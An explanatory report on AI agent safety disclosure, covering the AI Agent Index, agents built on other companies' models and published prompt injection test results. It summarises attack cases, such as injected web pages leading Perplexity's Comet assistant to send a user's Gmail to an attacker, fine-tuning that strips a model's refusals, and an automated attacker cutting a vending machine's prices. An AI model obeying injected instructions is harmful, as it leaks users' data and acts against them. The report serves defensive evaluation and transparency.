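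Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total, using public information up to December 31, 2025. They read documents and tried demonstrations but did not test the agents. Each researcher handled particular fields across all the agents, which helped keep the judgments consistent. A second researcher reviewed every entry and disagreed with the first on only 37. If the reviewer could see the first answer, this was a weaker check than two separate searches would have been.

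The team gave companies four weeks, from December 12, 2025, to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, with substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore contain only what outsiders could find.

### Missing safety information

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other entries (8%).

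Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. They were more open about some protections. Eighteen agents had a program for reporting vulnerabilities, and only nine had no documented guardrails.

Staufer and colleagues described the imbalance between capability and safety reporting as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company looks more careful than its evidence justifies. The imbalance in test results alone is fairly small, since nine agents had published capability scores and five had published internal safety results. Most developers had published neither. The gap between safety evidence and ordinary product information, such as prices and features, is larger.

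Security certificates were more common than safety tests. Only five agents had no documented compliance standard such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Such a certificate can reassure a business that its supplier controls access to stored data, but it doesn't show how often a malicious email could cause the supplier's agent to send that data to someone else.

The amount of missing information varied by type of agent. In the table, autonomy runs from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

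| Type of agent | Number | Empty safety fields | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 67 of 104 (64%) | 1–2 during design, 3–5 in operation |
| Browser | 5 | 25 of 40 (63%) | 4–5 |
| Chat | 12 | 41 of 96 (43%) | 1–3 |

These figures add up to 133 empty fields, two fewer than the main total. The University of Cambridge's press release about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 64% for browser agents and 63% for enterprise agents. The labels seem to have been swapped, since 13 enterprise agents with eight fields each make 104 fields. The two rates are nearly equal, so they don't show that browser agents are the least transparent.

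Chat agents tended to have more safety information than agents that can do more without supervision, but this may be mainly because of who makes them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish safety cards, and they made seven of the 12 chat agents in the AI Agent Index, compared with one of the five browser agents and two of the 13 enterprise agents.

### What counted as information about an agent

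Staufer and colleagues told annotators to record the safety features of the agent, not those of its underlying model. Tests of a model alone did not count unless the developer put them in the context of the agent. This rule suits a study of products, but it greatly increased the number of empty fields, because nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety results for the models themselves.

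Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results of their own, though many of them ran on models with extensive published tests. In the University of Cambridge's press release, Staufer criticized the many companies that report on the underlying model but disclose little or nothing about the agent itself.

The annotators did not apply the rule consistently. The AI Agent Index credits the Gemini app with safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code with results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The credit to Claude Code is easier to justify because its entry cites a section of the card on misuse of the model as an agent.

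#### The count of four agent-specific cards

The Index's best-known finding is that only four agents had their own system cards. These cards are quite different from one another.

| Product | Safety document | Among the 30 agents? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Full system card for a product and its new model | Yes |
| Codex | Addendum to a system card | Yes |
| Claude Code | Part of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
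| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Card for a specialized model, relying on safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |

In the paper's case study of ChatGPT agent, Staufer and colleagues counted only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as products with dedicated cards. That count makes sense if it excludes addenda and sections of a model's card. But Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not on the list of 30, so three of the listed agents have cards if those documents are included, and only one does if they are excluded.

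None of the four documents is a full card for a new product on an unchanged model, so the Index contains no example of the kind of card that critics of model-only documentation have asked for. OpenAI published a full card for ChatGPT agent, but it covers a new model as well as a product.

The figures for third-party testing have a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 23 of the 30 agents, which leaves seven with some, but they named only three with documented testing: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The AI Agent Index's entry for ChatGPT Agent also records biological tests by SecureBio, and its entry for Claude Code records a test by Gray Swan. The researchers may have used a stricter standard for the list of three.

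#### Empty and filled fields

Annotators wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" when they could confirm that something did not exist. A company that tests its agent thoroughly and keeps the results private gets the same "None found" as a company that runs no tests.

"None found" can also depend on how broadly an annotator searched. The AI Agent Index's entry for OpenAI's *Codex* lists "None found" for bug bounties, while its entry for ChatGPT agent mentions the company's general bug bounty program. For known incidents, "None found" may be a good sign, since it could mean that none occurred.

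A filled field may contain very little information. Filled fields contain 14 words on average. For example, Google's brief mention of unnamed outside raters is enough to fill the Gemini app's field for third-party testing. One of the eight safety fields is for benchmark scores, so a developer can fill it with coding scores published to advertise its agent.

Revisions to the Index also changed the totals. The February press release reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the revised paper reports 227. The agents and the cutoff date stayed the same, so the increase cannot mean that developers became more secretive. It suggests that small differences between totals mean little. The main finding does not depend on them, because so few agents had published safety results.

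### Why the two editions do not show a trend

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 67 systems as they stood on December 31, 2024, and found internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six.

| Public information | First edition, 67 systems | 2025 edition, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety evaluations or results | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| External or third-party testing | 6 (9%) | 7 (23%) |

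The percentages more than doubled in a year, mostly because the later survey covered 30 agents instead of 67. The number of agents with internal results did not change.

The first edition covered a much more varied group, including 18 academic projects, agents for robots and scientific research, and a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner. Casper and colleagues noted that most systems with formal safety testing came from a few large companies. Staufer and colleagues then added a test of impact and included only general-purpose products already available to the public. Those changes would have raised the share of agents with safety information even if developers had published nothing new.

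The AI Agent Index's questions also changed between editions. According to its *Further Details*, the team kept only nine fields unaltered, derived 16 from earlier ones, added 16 and deleted eight. To measure progress, researchers would have to follow the same products through both editions and ask the same questions each time.

The 2025 edition predates the launches of dots and Muse, so it cannot show whether disclosure improved with the always-on agents of 2026. Its results can serve as a baseline for a later survey that uses the same criteria.

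### Indices of models and their developers

Two other indices focus on companies that develop models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition came out in December 2025, rates how open developers are about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Companies that build agents on someone else's model are outside its main focus. Their customers can learn something about the model from its developer's rating, but not about the tools and permissions added to build the agent.

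The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Index, which compares the safety practices of AI companies. One of its indicators is for testing by outsiders before release. It covers the quality of that testing in more detail than the AI Agent Index does, including how long testers had access and whether they could switch off the model's protections.

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists OpenAI's testers, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft's red team. The longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. Some testers could use the model without its safety filters, or in a "helpful-only" version. A tester with only a few days and all the filters on could easily miss a dangerous ability.

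But the testers received early versions of a model, GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 was also the default model in Codex when the AI Agent Index recorded it, so the tests are relevant to the knowledge of hacking or biology that Codex might have. They are much weaker evidence that Codex's sandbox works or that Codex requests approval at the right time. A company could therefore do well on this indicator and still launch an agent whose own protections no outsider had tested.

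### Disclosure compared with safety

Surveys of disclosure can show what information about an agent is available to customers, journalists and regulators. This is valuable because people need published evidence to check a claim or compare two agents. Staufer warned in the press release that, without proper disclosure, vulnerabilities may come to light only when someone exploits them.

The surveys are poor evidence of how safe each agent is. Staufer and colleagues listed five agents with known incidents or reported security concerns: Gemini Enterprise, Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon and Perplexity's Comet. ChatGPT was also one of the three agents they named as having documented third-party testing, while many agents with little documentation had no known incidents. This doesn't show that the poorly documented agents are safer, because researchers and attackers may spend more time on popular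 products, and companies may not report what goes wrong. The list of five may also be incomplete, since the Claude Code entry records a cyber-espionage campaign.

An outdated document can also count as disclosure. The entry for ChatGPT agent takes its safety results from the July 2025 system card but lists GPT-5.1, a later model, among those available. According to one field, the agent can use stored memories, but according to another, OpenAI had disabled memory at launch. OpenAI may have turned memory on later, or the first field may describe ChatGPT in general. Readers can't tell from the entry whether the card's results apply to the agent as it was at the end of 2025.

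Casper and colleagues chose not to score developers, partly because a company could improve its score through "perfunctory, selective disclosure". For example, a company could write a sentence for every field without running any new tests. Staufer and colleagues did not publish an overall score for each agent either, but companies can still treat headline totals as targets.

Future editions of these surveys could record the model version, tools, safeguards and date behind each safety result. Annotators could then mark whether a result covers the current agent, an earlier version or only the underlying model. These categories would also give some credit for model-level testing, which would be fairer to developers whose agents share a well-tested model, because some of that testing applies to their products.

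## Products built on another company's model

Staufer and colleagues found that most agent developers outside China and the leading AI laboratories rely on models that other companies trained. When OpenAI builds dots on GPT-6 Astra, one company knows the model, the software around it and much about how people use it. With most other products, several companies each hold part of that knowledge, and a customer who wants all of it has to get it from each one.

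### The chain from model to user

A model developer trains the model, and a platform supplies tools for building agents on it. A deployer then builds or runs a particular agent, and a user gives it tasks.

| Role | Controls | Can see | Could document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (OpenAI) | Training, refusals, model updates | Its own tests, but little of the finished product | Behavior in typical agent set-ups; changes between versions |
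| Platform (HubSpot) | Templates, tools, default permissions | Part of what its customers do with their agents | Tests of its templates and default safeguards |
| Deployer (a business using HubSpot) | The agent's task, data, triggers and approvals | Results in its own business, but not the model's training | The model and settings it uses; errors it has found |
| User | Requests, sign-ins, confirmations | What the agent displays | Problems, by reporting them |

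One company can have several of these roles. Perplexity built and runs the Comet browser, so it can observe the agent at work. No company in the chain has much control over the websites and outside tools that an agent uses.

Model developers set conditions for companies that build on their models. For example, Anthropic bans writing malware, and Google prohibits bypassing required confirmations. Developers also leave some protections optional. Customers can't tell from these rules whether a deployer follows them or which optional protections it has turned on.

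According to Staufer and colleagues, enterprise platforms generally leave it to the businesses using them to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. Platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce offer guardrails as optional modules and give little information about built-in protections.

### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can read pages, search the browsing history and operate websites much as a person would. Staufer and colleagues rated its autonomy at levels 4 to 5 out of 5, the highest in the AI Agent Index. They found no published safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing and no capability scores.

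Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned from the security company before launch. In April 2025 the auditors found four prompt injection techniques that could make Comet's assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker. The user only had to ask for a summary of a page the attacker controlled. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the auditors' approach helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

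Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026, after the Index's cutoff date. The entry "none found" therefore matched the public record but was misleading about what Perplexity had done. Comet's first users could not have known the audit's findings or checked whether the fixes worked.

The fixes did not end the problem. On July 25, 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, told Perplexity about a similar weakness in its Comet browser. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed text from web pages to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. Perplexity put a first fix in place within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested the weakness was gone, so Brave published its findings a week later. It then discovered that Perplexity still had not fully fixed the weakness.

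Brave was developing its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in Comet's failures. But LayerX, a security company, also reported an attack on Comet that October. The attack needed only one manipulated link to reach applications connected to the browser, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025). Brave then found further weaknesses in Comet and other AI browsers. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, called prompt injection a systemic problem for AI browsers.

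Responsibility for these failures is shared. The security expert Bruce Schneier called prompt injection "a fundamental property of current LLM technology" in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), and a company that licenses a model cannot remove it. But Perplexity chose how Comet handled page text and what the assistant could access. Brave's proposed protections were all changes a browser maker could make, such as checking each action against the user's request and keeping the agent separate from ordinary browsing.

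#### Perplexity's later publications

Perplexity added safeguards for logins and purchases to its Comet assistant, along with a visible record of the assistant's actions, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The case study by Staufer and colleagues instead describes Comet as continuing without approval once a task has started, but it may describe an earlier version.

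In late 2025 Perplexity also released BrowseSafe, a system for detecting prompt injection. The Decoder reported that BrowseSafe detected 91% of attacks, but that it was unclear whether such systems could fully protect users.

Perplexity's researchers and university colleagues published a much larger study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. They started with pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read over the previous year. From about 1.1 million candidates, three AI models picked out 58,036 pages that seemed to contain a real attempt to redirect an agent. After removing private details and checking quality, the researchers kept 32,187 of these attacks. A deployer is well placed to publish such evidence because it comes from what the product encountered in use.

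The study also shows why a deployer can't rely on asking a good general model to watch for attacks. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general models, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Perplexity's own small detector for text wrongly flagged 1% to 7%, depending on the page format. Some models recognized an attack when asked to look for one but followed its instructions when carrying out a task.

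These results cover detectors and models, not Comet with all its protections working together.

### HubSpot's Breeze agents

HubSpot sells software for managing marketing, sales and customer records. Its customers build Breeze agents by filling in fields in ready-made prompts. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot's software selects the model, always one from OpenAI, so a customer may not know which of OpenAI's system cards applies.

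Breeze agents work mostly with a company's own databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. This limits the harm the agents can do elsewhere, but customer records are valuable and may include messages from strangers. The researchers found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent while it is running.

HubSpot's public safety information mainly covers compliance with SOC 2 and privacy rules such as the European Union's GDPR. HubSpot also uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, and had PacketLabs run a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found no methods or results for that test, so readers can't tell whether the testers tried to manipulate an agent or only looked for ordinary software flaws. Trail of Bits' account of its Comet audit shows that a security company can publish its techniques and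 findings once its client has had time to fix the problems.

#### What a security certificate covers

A SOC 2 audit covers controls such as who can open a database and how quickly former employees lose access. Even if these controls all work as intended, a hostile email could lead an AI sales agent to send a customer list to a stranger. The controls might not prevent this because the agent has permission to read the list and send email.

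To estimate how often this could happen, someone has to send the agent many hostile emails and count the failures. That rate may change whenever HubSpot switches models or a customer connects another tool, even if the certificate remains valid. ISO/IEC 42001 was written for AI, but it covers how an organization manages its AI systems, so certification under it does not provide a failure rate for a particular agent.

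#### Microsoft's transparency notes

Microsoft publishes transparency notes for many of its AI products, including Copilot products that rely on OpenAI's models. The notes explain how a system works, what its limits are and how a customer's choices can affect its behavior. Information about those choices is especially useful for platforms such as Copilot Studio, where customers build their own agents and their settings may matter as much as anything Microsoft did.

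Staufer and colleagues named Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the four companies with the most consistent and extensive safety reporting, but they found no agent-specific system card from Microsoft. A clear explanation of an agent's limits can help a customer set it up sensibly, but the customer also needs test results to choose between two platforms.

### Products that let users choose the model

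Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, lets programmers choose among models from several companies as well as Anysphere's own. Nine of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index explicitly support a choice of model providers. These products give users part of the control shown in the table above, because users can change the underlying model from one task to the next.

Safety results can vary widely between models even when the task and software stay the same. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless HTML pages, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 25%. Both models come from Anthropic, but a customer can't assume that results for one apply to the other.

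A company such as Anysphere could make this manageable by testing its sandbox and permission checks only when it changes them, since they should work whichever model the user picks. It would still have to test resistance to hijacking for each model it offers, and could publish the results side by side.

### Who should test the product

Deployers can argue that they did not train the model and cannot inspect it. If a model developer changes the model, a deployer may notice only when its product starts to behave differently. Model developers can reply that they don't know which accounts, data and instructions their customers will add. Staufer and colleagues warn that responsibility in such a chain may not clearly fall on any one company, and that buyers and regulators who rely on the model's documents may get false assurance.

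Both arguments are true, but they excuse less than they seem to, because a deployer can still test and protect a product built on a licensed model. It can attack its own product and count the failures without having the model's weights. It can also follow Trail of Bits' advice to companies that add AI to their products, which is to work out where untrusted data can travel, keep that data apart from instructions, give the agent only the permissions it needs, and run regular attack tests.

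A model developer can test a few typical set-ups, describe them exactly and announce changes to the model. Platforms such as HubSpot could do much of the remaining work. HubSpot's customers start from its templates, so it could test the most popular ones for many businesses that lack the skills or money to do so themselves. Each business would then only need to check its own changes.

### Products built on open-weight models

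Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without dealing with its developer. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP examines American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It focuses mainly on national security and covers three companies as examples, so it can't show how common any practice is. But it describes supply chains that companies rarely make public.

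Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Without such a relationship, a deployer may have nobody to warn it about a newly discovered flaw or help it investigate an incident.

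Customers may not be told which model a product is built on. Anysphere introduced Composer 2 as a match for leading American models at a lower price, and only later disclosed that it was built on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The House committees investigating Anysphere said the connection became public only after an outside developer identified it, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Anysphere's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. Until customers knew Composer 2 was built on Kimi, they could not look up existing safety tests of the original model. Those results might not fully apply to Composer 2 anyway, because Anysphere had trained the model further on code.

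Further training can also remove protections. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the report's example of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. An estimated $4,400 of work cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A deployer therefore needs to test the version it runs.

The report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This doesn't show that Composer 2 has the same flaw, but an ordinary coding test could easily miss it if it did. The committees accepted that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. American hosting wouldn't fix this flaw, though, because where a model runs doesn't affect the quality of the code it writes.

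Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would list the AI components in a product. Reuters reports in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Trump administration has separately considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

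Such disclosure would help customers find the right model documents, though they would still need tests of the product. It would also have to cover models other than the main one. Perplexity trained its BrowseSafe++ detectors from a small Qwen model, so an agent that runs on an American model could still depend on a Chinese one to detect hijacking.

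## Tests of how often agents are hijacked

Prompt injection tests give the clearest measurement of how a product differs from the model it is built on, because testers can run the same attacks on the same model with the product's safeguards on and off. The resulting attack success rate can be either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, so one test can produce two very different percentages.

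### Browser tests of Claude

In Anthropic's 123-case test of Claude in Chrome in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the extension's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. No whole number of cases out of 123 comes to 11.2%, so Anthropic probably ran cases more than once and averaged the results.

By November Anthropic was using an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates below are shares of the attacks that each model encountered.

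| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In August, the original safeguards halved the success rate of attacks. Against the November attacker, they cut it by little more than a fifth at best, and by only a twentieth for Opus 4.5. How well a safeguard works therefore depends on the attack. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

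Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, resisted nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's automated browser test, so the company created a harder one. It worked with professional red-teamers to find new attacks and chose 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Software checked whether each attack had worked.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives the 31.5% and 0.5% rates, which VentureBeat also reported. These are rates per attempt with the model's extended reasoning on, and the rates per scenario are higher. The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5, which gives results for Opus 4.8 in auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards.

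| Opus 4.8 in the browser test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, extended reasoning | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| No safeguards, no extended reasoning | 17.8% | 46.5% |
| Safeguards, extended reasoning | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Safeguards, no extended reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| Auto mode, extended reasoning | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Auto mode, no extended reasoning | 0.08% | 0.8% |

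Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome gives a rate below 0.08%, which probably comes from the auto mode results. One success in 1,290 attempts is 0.078%, and the extension's side panel now screens actions automatically by default. But the test the page describes seems more like the automated test from November 2025.

Changing the model can matter as much as adding safeguards. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate for Claude Mythos 5, released between the two, was 29.7%, so a newer model isn't always much more resistant. In auto mode, no attack succeeded against either Opus 5 or Mythos 5, so a report on the models alone would show a large difference that doesn't appear in the protected product.

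### The same model doing different work

A model's results can vary widely with the type of work. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 hijacking attempts in a coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

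Coding agents could still be hijacked despite the perfect coding score. In Anthropic's later tests, the stronger attacker succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning and no safeguards. It succeeded at least once in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, within 200 attempts at each.

For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, safeguards cut successful attempts by more than 98% in the browser, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use. Extended reasoning made Opus 4.8 easier to hijack in the browser and harder to hijack in coding, where the rate without it was 17.44%. These results are strong evidence that a developer needs to test each type of product for hijacking, even if they all run on the same model.

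### OpenAI's results by route of attack

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports the share of known attacks that the three models in the family resisted. The attacks arrived by different routes, including connectors, which link a model to outside apps, and function calling, which lets it use tools that a developer has defined. The table below converts OpenAI's figures to attack success rates. It also includes rates reported by TechRepublic for a test using GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and results on a Gray Swan benchmark from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

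| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Known attacks through search and function calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Red, attacks in outside content | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of the attacks through connectors but only 69.7% of those through search and function calling, which were stronger versions of the connector attacks. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on connectors and still be vulnerable to stronger attacks. Because the attacks differed in strength, the test does not show that function calling itself is riskier. The next model, GPT-5.5, scored perfectly on connectors, but OpenAI's table has no search and function-calling score for it.

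The most resistant of the three models was different in each of the last three tests. Terra did best against the known attacks, Luna against GPT-Red and Sol against Gray Swan's attacks.

The low GPT-Red rates also need context, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 to resist that attacker, although the test environments were new. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained the attacker against a group of defending models, so that it had to find new attacks as they improved. OpenAI then used those attacks to make GPT-5.6 more resistant.

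GPT-Red is nevertheless a strong attacker. In a copy of an earlier public contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to develop attacks on a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in its office, then to attack the real machine. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and canceling another customer's order. This is only one case, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a running product.

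OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attacks in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks' success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

### What a 0.5% success rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 39%.

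Real attempts are not independent. An attack may fail every time in one scenario, while another scenario may have a weakness that attackers can use repeatedly. Suppose that 19 of 20 scenarios are safe and attacks succeed 10% of the time in the other. The average is still 0.5% per attempt, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario has only about a 5% chance of success, because 95% of the scenarios are safe.

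Published results show the same pattern. The table compares the formula's predictions with testers' results. The Opus 4.5 results come from a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.8 results come from Anthropic's tests without safeguards.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
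| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |

The formula can also give too low a figure, because attackers learn from their failures and later attempts may be better. But repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers could practice on the test scenarios themselves, while real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up.

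If attacks as good as those in the browser test reached protected agents 10,000 times, a 0.5% success rate would mean about 50 hijackings on average, whether or not the attempts were independent. This matters because an attacker can put one malicious page on the public web and wait for many agents to read it.

#### Why the unit of counting matters

Models can differ widely in the share of attempts that succeed but only slightly in the share of scenarios that attackers break. In the browser test without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, but attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios with Opus 5 and nine with Sonnet 5. The attacks that worked on Opus 5 tended to work repeatedly, while most of those that worked on Sonnet 5 did so only once or twice.

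The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating the total number of hijackings, while the rate per scenario shows how many situations a persistent attacker could exploit.

The unit counted as a trial also affects how much a perfect score can prove. The perfect result in OpenAI's bulk email test of dots is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% if each of the 100 runs counts as one trial, or up to about 0.02% if each of the 16,600 attack emails counts as an independent trial. The emails within a run were not independent, because the same dot read all of them and one attacker wrote them, so the 0.02% limit is too optimistic.

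### Comparisons between developers

Gray Swan has run several tests that compare models from different companies. In the 2025 test of Opus 4.5, attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder. The week-long contest that Anthropic and Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2026 had 12 scenarios, four each for coding, browsing and other tools. The red-teamers did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not favor one company's. Opus 4.8 was less resistant to attacks than Opus 4.7 but more resistant than comparable models from other developers.

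Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark grew out of a larger public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* For the version in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that involved coding, operating a computer and using other tools. The final test used 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models.

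| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These tests are only partly independent of the companies whose models they rank. Gray Swan is a separate company, but Dziemian and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and of the American and British government institutes that test AI. Anthropic also published the results in the table, and its own models came first. The methods are somewhat reassuring, because every model faced the same attacks and Anthropic ran Claude without extra safeguards, while rivals' models may have had their own.

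The benchmark ranks models rather than finished products. Muse Spark's 16.5%, for example, doesn't show how often an attacker could hijack Meta's Muse agent, which also has Sentinel checking its actions.

### When two rates are comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from Gray Swan's benchmark, but they used different versions of it, so their figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI reports a hijacking rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts, and Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's version used 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the contest. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on that version and 20.0% on the other.

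Sol was tested on both versions, so it can serve as a rough reference. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was a little under a third. This suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra, though the added attacks may have affected the models differently. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most resistant model on the benchmark.

OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra as "safeguards-enabled", while Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards. Companies differ in which protections they leave out of their tests and do not always say which, so a published rate may reflect some of a product's protections.

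| Test | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser, coding and computer use tests | Separate results with and without |
| Gray Swan's contest, in the Opus 4.8 card | Off for Claude; rivals as customers get them |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, in the Opus 5 card | Off for Claude; possibly on for rivals |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, in the GPT-6 Astra card | On for Astra; not stated for GPT-5.6 Sol |
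| OpenAI's tests with known attacks and GPT-Red | Not stated |
| OpenAI's email tests of dots | Dots' confirmation rules applied; others not stated |

OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra say that the company left out production safeguards when it tested jailbreaks. They say this only in the sections on jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also left out the safeguards in its prompt injection tests.

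A comparison can also be unfair when the attacks were developed against one of the models being compared. Red-teamers developed the attacks in Anthropic's browser test against Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 40.0% of attempts succeeded against that model, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had the lower rate per attempt in coding and computer use, so its worse browser result may partly reflect attacks designed for it. Anthropic similarly warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on Gray Swan's benchmark was not directly comparable, because participants had used that model to find the attacks.

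Two hijacking rates are comparable only if the tests used the same attacks, type of work, number of attempts, unit of counting, safeguards and reasoning settings. The attackers should also have developed their methods against both models or neither. It helps to know how much useful work each agent completed because, as OpenAI notes, a model that does less is naturally harder to attack. Results from a single table usually come closest to meeting these conditions.

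Anthropic found no successful browser attacks against Opus 5 in auto mode, and OpenAI found no successful email attacks against dots. A customer cannot tell from these results which agent is harder to hijack, because the attackers, tasks and products were all different.

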